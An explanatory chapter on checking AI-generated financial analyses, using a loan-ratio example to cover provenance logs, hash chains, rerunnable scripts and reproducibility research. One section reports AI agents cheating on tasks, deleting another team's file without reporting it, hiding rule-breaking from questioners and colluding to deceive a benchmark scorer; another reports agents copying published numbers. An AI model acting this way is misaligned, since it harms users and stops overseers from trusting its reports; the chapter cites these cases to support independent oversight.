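PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains its three basic classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as a file or a figure. An *activity* is a process, such as a query. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, including people and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

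Standard relations connect the three. The loan answer of 1.28 might look like this:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `query` used `forecast.csv` | The query read the company's forecast |
| `rows` wasGeneratedBy `query` | The query returned some rows |
| `calculation` used `rows` | The calculation started from those rows |
| `1.28` wasGeneratedBy `calculation` | The calculation produced the answer |
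| `calculation` wasAssociatedWith `AI system` | The AI system ran the calculation |
| `AI system` actedOnBehalfOf `loan officer` | The loan officer had requested it |

A reviewer can start at 1.28 and follow the statements back to the forecast. If the company later withdraws the forecast, the bank can also start from the forecast and find every answer that depended on it.

But all six statements would be true whether the query returned five rows or four. PROV provides the structure, though the log still needs enough detail for a reviewer to find an error.

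### What to record

For an AI analysis, a useful log contains at least seven things.

| Item | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| The exact request, including any standing instructions | "What is the lowest ratio of cash flow to payment over the five years?" |
| The model's version and settings | Its full name, version and temperature |
| A fingerprint of each file | A short code calculated from the contents of `forecast.csv` |
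| The rows and columns read | Years 1 to 5, cash flow column |
| Every query and tool call, with its result | The text of the query and the rows it returned |
| Human edits | Who changed year 1's cash flow, when, and both values |
| The source of each reported figure | The entry that produced 1.28 |

Ojewale and colleagues use an imaginary bank to show why the model's version and settings matter. Months after the bank launches a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages, a customer complains that it recommended an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running on the day of the recommendation, with which instructions and settings, and who approved them. Ojewale and colleagues write that at many organizations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

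Accountants had a good format for logging human edits by 1965. Haskins & Sells reproduce a register in which the computer printed each price before and after a change, such as pea soup going from 5.956 to 6.001. The department that had requested the changes then checked that the computer had made all of them correctly and no others. If an analyst at the bank raises year 1's cash flow from 290,000 to 310,000, the log should contain both numbers, because the change turns a failing loan into a passing one.

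*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log for AI agents that separately records the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and what changed as a result. This separation is useful because software between the model and the data may alter a request. For example, the model might request the whole forecast, but a tool might return only the first page.

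### A log that exposes the missing year

Here is a short log for the answer of 1.28, with an invented fingerprint.

| Entry | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 | Request: "What is the lowest ratio of cash flow to payment over the five years?" |
| 2 | Opened `forecast.csv`, fingerprint 7c1e: 5 yearly rows |
| 3 | Ran `SELECT year, cash_flow FROM forecast WHERE year > 1`: 4 rows, years 2 to 5 |
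| 4 | Divided each cash flow by 250,456: 1.28, 1.36, 1.44, 1.52 |
| 5 | Took the minimum of entry 4: 1.28 |
| 6 | Replied "1.28", from entry 5 |

The file had five rows and the query returned four. A record count makes the same comparison, but here the lender doesn't have to rely on the AI to count its own rows. Entry 3 also contains the cause, the filter `WHERE year > 1`, which excludes year 1. A simple program could compare the two counts for thousands of loans and pass any mismatch to a person.

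A row can also disappear without such a condition. If someone typed year 1's cash flow as "290,000 (est.)", the software might reject the row because the value isn't a number. The log should then list the rejected row and the reason. Haskins & Sells call this an *error listing* and treat it as part of the audit trail, since it shows staff which transactions the computer did not process.

### A complete log of a wrong answer

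Now suppose the AI averages the ratios. Entries 1 and 2 are the same as before.

| Entry | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 3 | Ran `SELECT year, cash_flow FROM forecast`: 5 rows, years 1 to 5 |
| 4 | Divided each cash flow by 250,456: 1.16, 1.28, 1.36, 1.44, 1.52 |
| 5 | Took the mean of entry 4: 1.35 |
| 6 | Replied "1.35", from entry 5 |

The answer is wrong even though the log is complete, the row counts match, every calculation is correct, and the reported figure has a source. To find out why, a reviewer has to compare "lowest" in entry 1 with "mean" in entry 5.

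That comparison is easy here, but other misreadings are harder to spot. In the benchmark task where seven agents gave a company's share capital balance instead of the cash movement, a reviewer with a perfect log could have found the cell containing 933.6 million. The reviewer would still have needed to know that this was the wrong quantity. Since the strongest agents now fail mostly through misreading and poor judgment, many of their wrong answers could come with faultless logs.

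*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, makes a similar distinction. A log can establish that one piece of data was calculated from another, but not that the calculation was the right one. False information can also cause an action without justifying it.

### Fingerprints and chained entries

The fingerprint in entry 2 is the output of a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code. The lender can calculate the fingerprint of its own copy of the forecast, and if it matches the one in the log, the AI opened the same file. A match doesn't prove that the AI used the whole file, as the first log shows, or that the company sent the right one.

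Hash functions can also protect the log. In a *hash chain*, the code for each entry depends on the code for the entry before it. A toy version multiplies the previous code by three and adds the number in the current entry. Three entries from the first log record that the file has 5 rows, the query returned 4, and the script calculated 4 ratios. The first code is 5, the second is 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, and the third is 3 × 19 + 4 = 61.

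| What someone does to the log | Codes after recalculation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 19, **61** |
| Changes the rows returned from 4 to 5 | 5, 20, **64** |
| Swaps the first two entries | 4, 17, **55** |
| Deletes the second entry | 5, **19** |

Anyone who wrote down the original final code, 61, will notice each of these changes. In the toy version, a forger could bring the final code back to 61 by changing the second entry to 5 and the third to 1. But with a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a substitute that gives the same code is practically impossible.

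The final code must be kept where the forger can't reach it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on securing AI-controlled robots, points out that a chain doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new one. Its system therefore signs the latest code at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. The lender could have the software email the final code with the answer.

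Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by editing, deleting and reordering entries, and by creating two conflicting versions of the same history. It detected every change and raised no false alarms, which is not surprising because the mathematics is designed to detect such changes. The low overhead, typically 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, is more informative.

They also published the codes on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider this worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have no neutral record-keeper they both trust. They say a hash chain is enough for a bank's internal reviews if the bank keeps it on storage that nobody can overwrite.

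The chain doesn't ensure that the entries are true. If the software records five rows when the query returned four, the chain will preserve the wrong number. If an intruder takes control of the computer, the chain protects earlier entries but can't guarantee later ones.

### Why the model should not write the log

Wang and colleagues sort records by who made them. *Instrumented* records come from the software that runs the agent. *Declared* records, which they consider the weakest, are the agent's own statements, including its citations and reasoning trace. *Inferred* records fall between the two. A person or another model adds them afterward, for example by judging which document influenced a decision.

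An agent that writes "I read all five years" produces a declared record. The count of four rows in entry 3 is an instrumented record, because the database software counted the rows as it returned them. In the system that Souza and colleagues built, a programmer adds one line above the code for each tool. The software then saves the tool's inputs and outputs automatically, and the agent has no control over what is recorded.

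Agents sometimes take actions that a reviewer would want to know about, and they may not report them. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

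Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Someone with only the agent's account would not have learned of the deletion, but a log kept by the storage system would have included it.

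The tests measured cheating, not false reporting, and none of the published examples is a loan calculation. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that the agent would misreport 63% of a bank's loans. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, a bank that runs 10,000 analyses a year can't assume that the agent's own account is always complete. Even if the lowest rate in these tests carried over to the bank's work, the agent would cheat in about 80 of those analyses.

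In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. When asked, the models didn't consistently disclose this, and their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention it either. AISI found the attempts by having another AI system read each model's full reasoning and actions, and it warns that this monitor may have missed some.

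The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it, since an agent that can edit files might edit the log. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

An agent's explanations are still worth keeping because they can help the lender decide what to check, but the log should label them as the agent's own statements.

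### Do logs help people find errors?

Research on logs for AI agents has mostly been about how to build them. Souza and colleagues tried their log on a system that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing to control a metal 3D printer. The printer builds a part layer by layer, and an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can spoil everything that follows. With the log, a user can trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind it. The evaluation, which Souza and colleagues call preliminary, shows that such tracing works but doesn't measure how many more errors people find with the log.

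Bindschaedler and colleagues did measure one benefit of their structured log. When they searched it for entries relevant to an incident, every result was relevant. When they searched the same kind of information as plain text, only 7.7% of the results were relevant to a question about which agent had asked another to do a task, and 1.3% to a question about safety rules. A person using the text search would have had to read about 13 results to find one relevant entry for the first question and about 77 for the second.

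This is a large saving for someone who already knows that something went wrong and what to search for. A lender reading an ordinary-looking 1.28 knows neither, so the result doesn't show that logs help people notice wrong answers. The chatbot experiments by Law and colleagues come closer to showing this, but they measured ratings rather than errors found.

Wang and colleagues also looked at 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain from sources to final answer. The case for logs therefore rests mainly on examples like the missing year, where it is clear how the log would help, rather than on a measured detection rate.

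### Gaps in the log

A log contains only what passes through the software that keeps it. Suppose the query returns all five rows and the next entry is the reply, "1.28". The AI did the divisions internally, so no entry records them. The lender knows that year 1 was available but not whether the AI used it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their log, partly for privacy and partly because some AI companies' contracts may forbid recording them. Even a full trace would only be the AI's own account of its working.

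The lender can guard against this by requiring the AI to do every calculation with a tool and rejecting any figure that doesn't link to a logged result. The "1.28" has no source, which is reason enough to send it back.

A log that covers only the AI's tools will also have no record of changes people make outside them. For example, an analyst might open `forecast.csv` in Excel and overwrite year 1's cash flow before the AI reads the file. If the bank recorded the file's fingerprint when the forecast arrived, it can detect the change because the fingerprint will no longer match.

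A hash chain reveals changes to what the software recorded, but an event that never reached the log leaves no break in the chain. The chain therefore can't show that a log meets the engineer Jon Peha's standard, quoted in *On Auditing Audit Trails*, that records should contain "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't guarantee completeness.

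Other logs are too long to read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that at 512 bytes an entry, a 1,000-entry run takes about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would take half a terabyte, not counting the documents the entries refer to. The storage is manageable, but a person spending a minute on each entry would need nearly 17 hours to read a single run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For a loan, it makes sense to keep every entry that leads to a reported figure and summarize the others, such as the AI's failed attempts to open a file.

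A detailed log of a loan analysis contains the borrower's finances, and perhaps its customers' names. An outside reviewer may have no right to see all of that. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only fingerprints and basic details, such as times and tool names, in the log itself. They encrypt the full contents separately, with a different key for each entry, so a bank can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The auditor depends on the bank's cooperation, because the bank decides which keys to hand over. Each batch of entries also has a master key, and anyone who obtains it, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

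## Rerunning the analysis as code

A log shows the lender what an AI system did once. If the lender also asks for a script, it can repeat the calculation or rerun it with a changed input. The script specifies the file it reads, the rows it keeps and the formula it applies, so a reviewer can inspect more than the result, 1.28.

This works only if the answer came from the script. An AI might calculate a figure some other way and then write code to go with it, so the lender should run the script and use the number it prints, not the one in the chat.

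### What to keep with the script

A *rerunnable analysis* keeps the code, data and software environment together so that another person can produce the same result.

| Keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The script and the command that runs it | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
| A fixed copy of the data | The company revises its forecast, and the rerun gives a new number for that reason alone |
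| The versions of the language and its packages (add-on software) | An update changes or removes a function that the script uses |
| The random seed, if there is one | A simulation gives a slightly different answer each time |
| The expected output | Nobody can tell whether the rerun matched |

The loan test needs no seed because it uses no random numbers. But suppose the cash flows are uncertain, and the lender simulates 1,000 possible futures to estimate the chance of failing the test. If 50 of them fail, the estimate is 5%. Another 1,000 futures would give a slightly different figure, typically between 4.3% and 5.7%. The *seed* is the starting value for the random number generator. With the same seed, every run draws the same 1,000 futures, so the lender gets exactly 5% each time. This doesn't make the estimate more accurate, because that would require simulating more futures.

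AI systems are fairly good at writing code that runs but worse at listing the software it needs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three coding agents 50 programming tasks and asked them to list the exact version of every package. The researchers then ran each project on a system with almost nothing else installed. In Python, 88% of Codex's projects, 86% of Claude Code's and 32% of Gemini's ran the first time. After the agents saw the error messages and made repairs, every Python project ran. So a script that crashes on the lender's computer may only be missing a package.

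Vangala and Malik also had Claude Code repeat each task, and it rarely chose the same packages twice. Saving the software list from the run that produced the answer is therefore better than asking for a new one later.

### A script that is wrong every time

Here is a short Python script for the loan.

```python
forecast = [(1, 290000), (2, 320000), (3, 340000), (4, 360000), (5, 380000)]
payment = 250456

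ratios = [(year, cash / payment) for year, cash in forecast]
tested = ratios[1:]
print(round(min(ratio for year, ratio in tested), 2))
```

The first line pairs each year with its cash flow, and the line beginning `ratios` divides each cash flow by the payment. The next line is wrong because `[1:]` drops year 1. The script prints 1.28 every time it runs, on any computer.

| Question | Answer for this script |
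|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Yes |
| Does it give the same number as before? | Yes, 1.28 every time |
| Is the number right? | No, it should be 1.16 |

A rerun answers only the first two questions. To get at the third, the lender can ask for two additions just above the last line:

```python
for year, ratio in tested:
    print(year, round(ratio, 2))
assert len(tested) == 5, "The test must cover five years"
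```

The first addition prints a small table of the years that go into the answer:

```
2 1.28
3 1.36
4 1.44
5 1.52
```

The second is an *assertion*, a condition that must hold for the program to continue. Because `tested` has four items, the script stops with the message "The test must cover five years" before it prints the answer.

The assertion will miss the dropped year if it checks the wrong list. `assert len(ratios) == 5` would pass, because `ratios` still has all five years and the script drops one afterward. A count can also be right when the years are wrong, so it is safer to compare the year labels with 1 to 5 as well.

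The lender should take the number of years, five, from the request rather than let the AI choose it. If the AI treated year 1 as exempt, it would write `== 4` and the check would pass. An assertion about years also won't catch averaging, because a script that averages the years to get 1.35 uses all five.

### How often published research code reproduces

Scientists have shared code for years, so there is good evidence on how often others can rerun it. Much of the older evidence is about *notebooks*, documents that combine code, explanations and saved results.

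Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to rerun 15,817 notebooks automatically. The required software installed for 10,388 of them, and 1,203 ran to the end. Of those, 879 gave the original results, which is under 6% of the notebooks they started with. The other 324, more than a quarter of those that finished, gave different results. Missing or unusable packages caused about 72% of the crashes, and missing data files about 14%.

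A person might have fixed many of those crashes in minutes, which an automatic test can't do. But some failures come from the notebook format. Authors can run the steps in any order and may change step 1 after running step 3, so the saved result may not match what a run from top to bottom would produce. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes a large study in which trying other orders raised the share of notebooks that reproduced from 4.9% to 15%. If an AI delivers a notebook, the lender should clear the notebook's memory and run every step in order before looking at the answer.

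More recently, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, picked 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024 and tried to reproduce them by hand, spending up to an hour on the errors in each. Only two fully reproduced, and two more might have with extra time. Another 11 failed because data files were missing, and four had software problems. The sample is small, but these were recent papers in a leading journal, and the main obstacle was missing data rather than code.

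*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked at 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only about 24% of them. Analysts then tried to reproduce claims from 145 papers, and their success depended heavily on the materials they had.

| What the analysts had | Reproduced exactly | Exactly or approximately |
|---|---|---|
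| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Only the sources behind the data | 11% | 38% |

Authors who share code may also be more careful, so the code itself may not explain the whole difference. "Approximately" is a loose standard for a lender. It allows a difference of up to 15%, and 1.28 is about 10% above 1.16, so the two figures match even though the loan passes with one and fails with the other.

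*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) provides the best evidence that reproducible results can be wrong. It covers 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. Independent teams reproduced the published results about 85% of the time, but found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as broken file paths. Even if every study that failed to reproduce contained an error, about one in ten studies must have reproduced despite having one. The errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a main variable with the wrong labels. Not all of the errors changed a conclusion, but the teams probably missed some.

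Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different software, much as an auditor builds a shadow model. Of 23 such attempts, 3 showed major differences from the original and 10 showed minor ones. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed differences caused by the code itself.

### When an AI agent does the rerunning

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. Codex often couldn't get the code to run because of missing packages or file locations that existed only on the author's computer. Both agents used models from early 2026, so the gap may have changed. Apart from ten impossible tasks, every task had a result that people had already reproduced three times, so the agents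 had unusually good material.

The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code, and the right response was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to choose the analysis closest to the published one. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The paper presents this as evidence that a leading prompt corrupts the agents, but for Claude Code, seeing the answer was enough. The leading prompt made things no worse. (With ten tasks and three runs each, the difference between 63.3% and 70% is two answers.)

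So the lender should save 1.28 as the expected output but keep it from any agent that reruns the analysis. A short script can then compare the agent's result with 1.28. The agent should also list every change it made to get the code running, since a fix that skips a faulty row could change the answer.

Agents are much worse at reproducing a paper's results when they have less to work with. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested them on machine learning papers. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, but 12% of those without code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had agents write new code for social science papers, and the strongest models exactly matched just over 40% of the main statistics they produced.

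In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. Data problems caused 60% of the failures, and the agent's own mistakes caused 11%.

*ReproBridge* (2026) shows that better packaging makes results easier to reproduce. After coding agents prepared improved packages with working code, software setup and instructions, all four models tested reproduced more than 90% of the results on average. Removing the code or the software setup hurt reproduction the most. A lender can ask for the AI that wrote the analysis to package it the same way, and for someone else to test the package on a clean computer.

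### Scripts that ask a model for a number

Everything so far assumes that the script does the same thing each time, which it may not if one of its lines sends a question to a language model. Suppose the script asks a model to read the company's business plan and return year 1's cash flow. The model may return 290,000 today and 310,000 next week, perhaps because the plan gives one figure before a planned asset sale and one after. The lowest ratio then rises from 1.16 to 1.24 and the loan passes, although nobody has changed the script or the plan.

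The usual remedy is to save the model's response and have later runs read the saved copy. The lender should keep the exact prompt, document, model version and date with that copy. Every rerun then gives 1.16, and a reviewer can compare the 290,000 figure with the plan.

The saved response doesn't show why the model produced that figure or whether it would produce it again. This matters less when a reviewer can find the figure in the plan. But if the script uses the model to judge which customers are likely to renew their contracts, the reviewer has no page to check the answers against. Saving the answers makes the total repeatable, but the lender still has to assess them as judgments.

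Spreadsheets have the same problem when a cell calls a model. In August 2025 Microsoft began testing a `=COPILOT()` function that sent a prompt and some cells to a model and put the reply in the sheet. Microsoft warned that results could change over time even with the same inputs, and advised using ordinary formulas for anything that needed accuracy or reproducibility. To keep a result, users could copy the cell and paste it back as a value. Reckoning Machines' *Three Things a Spreadsheet Model Knows That the Language Model Doesn't*, whose author is promoting a rival product, points out that this turns the formula into a constant. The number then stays fixed, but the cell is no longer linked to the prompt that produced it.

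The function stopped working on 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*. Old workbooks still show the last results, but a cell that recalculates returns the error `#NAME?`. A lender who opens such a workbook might see an ordinary 1.28 that nobody can now reproduce.

Google Sheets has a similar `=AI()` function that handles changes more carefully. When someone edits the prompt or a cell it refers to, the function keeps the old output and marks it as out of sync until the user refreshes it (Google, 2025). This warns the reviewer that the output doesn't come from the current inputs. But refreshing runs the model again, which may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the edit.

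### Live data and choices made before the code

A script that downloads its data can also give a different answer even if nobody has edited the script. If it looks up the current interest rate and the rate has risen from 8% to 9%, the annual payment rises from 250,456 to 257,092 and the lowest ratio falls from 1.16 to 1.13. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) notes that the online services a program uses are part of its environment and may change.

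The lender should save each download with its date and rerun the script twice, first on the saved data and then on new data. If the first run doesn't match the old answer, something in the code or software has changed. If it does match, any difference in the second run comes from the data.

Other choices are made before the script's first line. The loan script begins with 290,000 and doesn't record whether that is before or after tax. If someone deducted tax before typing in the figure, a rerun will use the same figure and won't reveal the deduction. Research code often has this gap. In the study of 110 articles, only about 30% of the packages included the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, a rerun began with data that the authors had already prepared.

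Even choices that are visible in the code may be hard to defend. The same teams tried reasonable alternatives, such as adding a control variable or excluding outliers, and 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant in the same direction. When they changed how the study measured its outcome, only 45% did, though that figure comes from just 96 tests. Rerunning the original script would have reproduced the original results in all these cases, because the same choices are written into it.

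It helps if the script starts from the original file and does all the cleaning itself. The AI should also list the choices it made and any versions of the analysis it tried and dropped, since a finished script contains only the version it kept.

### Who can read the script

A script helps only if somebody reads it. The main argument for a bank to use a workbook instead is that far more of its staff can check one. Many loan officers have used formulas like `=MIN(D3:D6)` for years, but few have ever written code like `min(ratios[1:])`, even though the formula isn't really clearer.

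That is a good argument, but it shows only that more people *can* check a workbook. In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues described earlier, people who could see the formulas found no more errors than those who saw only the values. One programmer who reads every line of the script may be a better check than several colleagues who glance at a workbook.

Another approach is to translate the code for people who don't program. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, in *Co-audit*, call software that does this a *co-audit tool*, because it helps people double-check AI output. One technique, *grounded abstraction matching*, describes the generated code in plain English so that users can see how the system interpreted their request and reword it if necessary. For the loan, the description might be "the lowest ratio from year 2 to year 5", which almost anyone could compare with the request.

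In *COLDECO*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues argue that such descriptions may not be enough, because code that matches the user's intention can still go wrong on particular data. In their example, a user asks for a column of people's initials. According to the description, the code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, which sounds right. But the code returns nothing for anyone without a middle name.

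Their tool, an Excel add-in called ColDeco, adds two features to the descriptions. It can split a calculation into *helper columns*, which show each intermediate step in the sheet. It also groups rows that the code treats the same way and shows one example from each group. In the initials example, the nine people with middle names are in one group and the two without are in the other, so the blank result is easy to see even in a long table.

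Because fixed rules produce the descriptions and helper columns from the code, both are more dependable than the AI's own explanation of its work.

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, who had up to seven minutes to decide whether each of four AI-generated solutions was correct. Two were correct, and two had a bug that affected a few rows. Participants judged the correct solutions accurately in 43 of 48 attempts, but the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. They ran out of time in 16 of the other 28 attempts and answered wrongly in 12. The faulty solutions were also more complex, so the bugs may not be the only reason for the difference.

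Helper columns didn't produce a significant improvement. Six of the 12 people who had them misjudged one of the faulty solutions, compared with three of the 12 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with helper columns had to split the calculation four times to reach the bug. Participants still liked the feature. One called it a "show-your-work button", and participants rated it 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values.

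The study had no comparison group working without a tool, so it doesn't show how much ColDeco helps overall. Eighteen of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, so the results may be too optimistic for a typical loan officer. But the results fit the earlier experiments on confidence, in that people can be pleased with a checking tool without finding more errors.

A lender who can't read Python can already check the script's result in a spreadsheet. The script can write its five ratios to a workbook, with the year and cash flow beside each one and a live `=MIN(D2:D6)` formula underneath. If the workbook gives 1.16 and the script prints 1.28, the lender knows something is wrong with the script and can ask a programmer to check one line instead of the whole script.

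## Choosing the checks and stating what was verified

A lender checking the analysis of a five-year loan could inspect the workbook, rebuild the calculation, consult a second AI system, read the trace and the log, and rerun the code in one afternoon. The same work could take weeks for a large financial model, so the reviewer has to choose which checks to run. It makes sense to start with those that can end the review early.

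### The order of checks

1. Fix the decision and the cost of a mistake. The reviewer writes down what the answer is for and how far it could move before the decision changed. For the loan, an error changes the decision only if it moves the lowest ratio across 1.20. Pickard notes that auditors under time pressure are often tempted to skip this stage, although it shows them where to concentrate.
2. Write down the question before looking at the answer.
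3. Ask for the working, ideally in the original request, plus a log if the software keeps one.
4. Run the cheap output-only tests, starting with the worst year's ratio. If the answer fails and the contract doesn't explain why, the lender sends it back without checking further.
5. Choose deeper checks for the errors that would do the most harm. Pickard suggests a full parallel computation if a wrong result would have serious consequences. A workbook that the bank will reuse for years also needs inspection and a range of scenarios.
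6. Resolve every difference by tracing it to the data, the contract or a formula. The reviewer keeps notes on results that pointed the other way, as well as those that support the conclusion.
7. Accept the answer, restrict its use or refuse it.

How far to go in step 5 depends on what the answer will be used for, not on how advanced the AI is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, takes this view in a framework for its examiners. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

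A bank may also have tested the AI system before letting staff use it. Those tests provide less assurance if every loan officer words the request differently. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for British audit firms, says a more extensive review of each output may be appropriate where staff write their own prompts.

### Restricting or refusing an answer

Banks already grade their models in a similar way. FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of procedures for American bank examiners, lists "pass", "pass with conditions" and "fail" as possible grades. Examiners check that a conditional pass comes with specific conditions and that nobody has played down a finding to let a model pass. If a failed model is still in use, they ask why. The procedures cite guidance that regulators have since withdrawn, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance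 for Banks* (2026) explains, but the three grades are still a useful format.

For the loan, a restriction might be "use 1.16 for this decision only, and recalculate if the forecast changes". This suits an answer that the reviewer has reproduced with one set of inputs without seeing the formulas, because the formulas may contain an error that appears only with other inputs.

A reviewer can sometimes accept an analysis without seeing its working. A lender who has the contract and the five cash flows can calculate 1.16 in a few minutes, and then it hardly matters how the AI got there. The reviewer should refuse the analysis when they can't establish the answer any other way and a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Examples are a 30-year forecast delivered as a single figure, and advice to lend at 8.5% with no reasons that the lender can test.

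The lender should also insist on seeing the working if the same calculation will run again on new inputs, or if an auditor or a court may later ask what the decision was based on. If a supplier has the workbook but won't share it, the lender can reasonably refuse the answer even when less is at stake, because the supplier could simply email it. It matters less if an AI company withholds a raw reasoning trace.

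An explanation that the AI writes afterward is no substitute for checking the analysis. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the documentation standard for audits of American public companies, has a comparable rule for human auditors. If an audit file doesn't show that the team did the work, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it did. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself.

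A refusal should tell the supplier what to send.

### Which check catches which error

In the table below, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the check works. A *fabrication* is a figure or source the AI invented.

| Error | Inspection | Shadow model | Output-only tests | Second system | Trace | Log | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 32% (M) | Good (I) | Some (I) | 74% (M) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Poor (I) |
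| Omitted data | 52% (M) | Good (I) | Good (I) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Good (I) | Poor (I) |
| Faulty formula | 6–69% (M) | Good (I) | Some (I) | At most 50% (M) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Poor (M) |
| Misreading | 48% (M) | Good (I) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Good (I) | Some (I) | Poor (I) |
| Poor assumption | Some (I) | Poor (I) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) |
| Latent error | Some (I) | Some (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) |
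| Fabrication | Poor (I) | Good (I) | Some (I) | Some (I) | Poor (I) | Good (I) | Some (I) |

Only seven of the 49 entries are measured, and none comes from checking a current AI system's work. The inspection figures combine two experiments in which people read spreadsheets, and the 48% is for planning errors, the closest category to misreading. The second-system figures come from old models: GPT-4 locating one faulty entry in a financial statement, and 20 systems that each found at most two of four faulty formulas. The measured entry for rerunning comes from the 110 economics and political science articles, some of which had results that reproduced despite coding errors.

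The shadow model's "good" entries apply when the reviewer takes the inputs from the original documents and the specification from the request. The entries in the rerun column apply when the rerun uses the same code and data.

None of the checks is good at finding poor assumptions, which are common. Britain's National Audit Office reports in *Quality assurance of models* that it still finds unrealistic assumptions and optimism bias in government models. The best defense is probably a reviewer who knows the business and works out what an assumption implies. Pickard's example is revenue growth of 10% a year, which may be reasonable for a year or two. After ten years, though, revenue would be 2.6 times its starting level, and the reviewer should ask who would buy that much.

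### How much risk a clean result leaves

Suppose 30% of a bank's AI analyses contain an error that would change the decision. A reviewer applies a check that finds 63% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the analysis is still wrong is

0.30 × 0.37 / (0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70) = 13.7%, or about 14%.

The calculation is easier to follow with 2,000 analyses, of which 600 are wrong.

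| Checks passed | Wrong analyses left | Right analyses left | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| First check, which finds 63% | 222 | 1,400 | 14% |
| A second, independent check that finds 50% | 111 | 1,400 | 7% |
| A second check that finds only what the first would have found | 222 | 1,400 | 14% |

The last two rows show how much correlated errors matter.

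The 30% is invented for illustration, and the 63% is the typical rate at which people find individual errors in spreadsheets, so it may not apply to decision-changing errors in AI work. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 5% of analyses are wrong, about 2% of those that pass the first check are wrong, but if 60% are wrong, the figure is 36%. False alarms matter less. If the check also rejects 10% of the correct analyses, the 14% rises to 15%.

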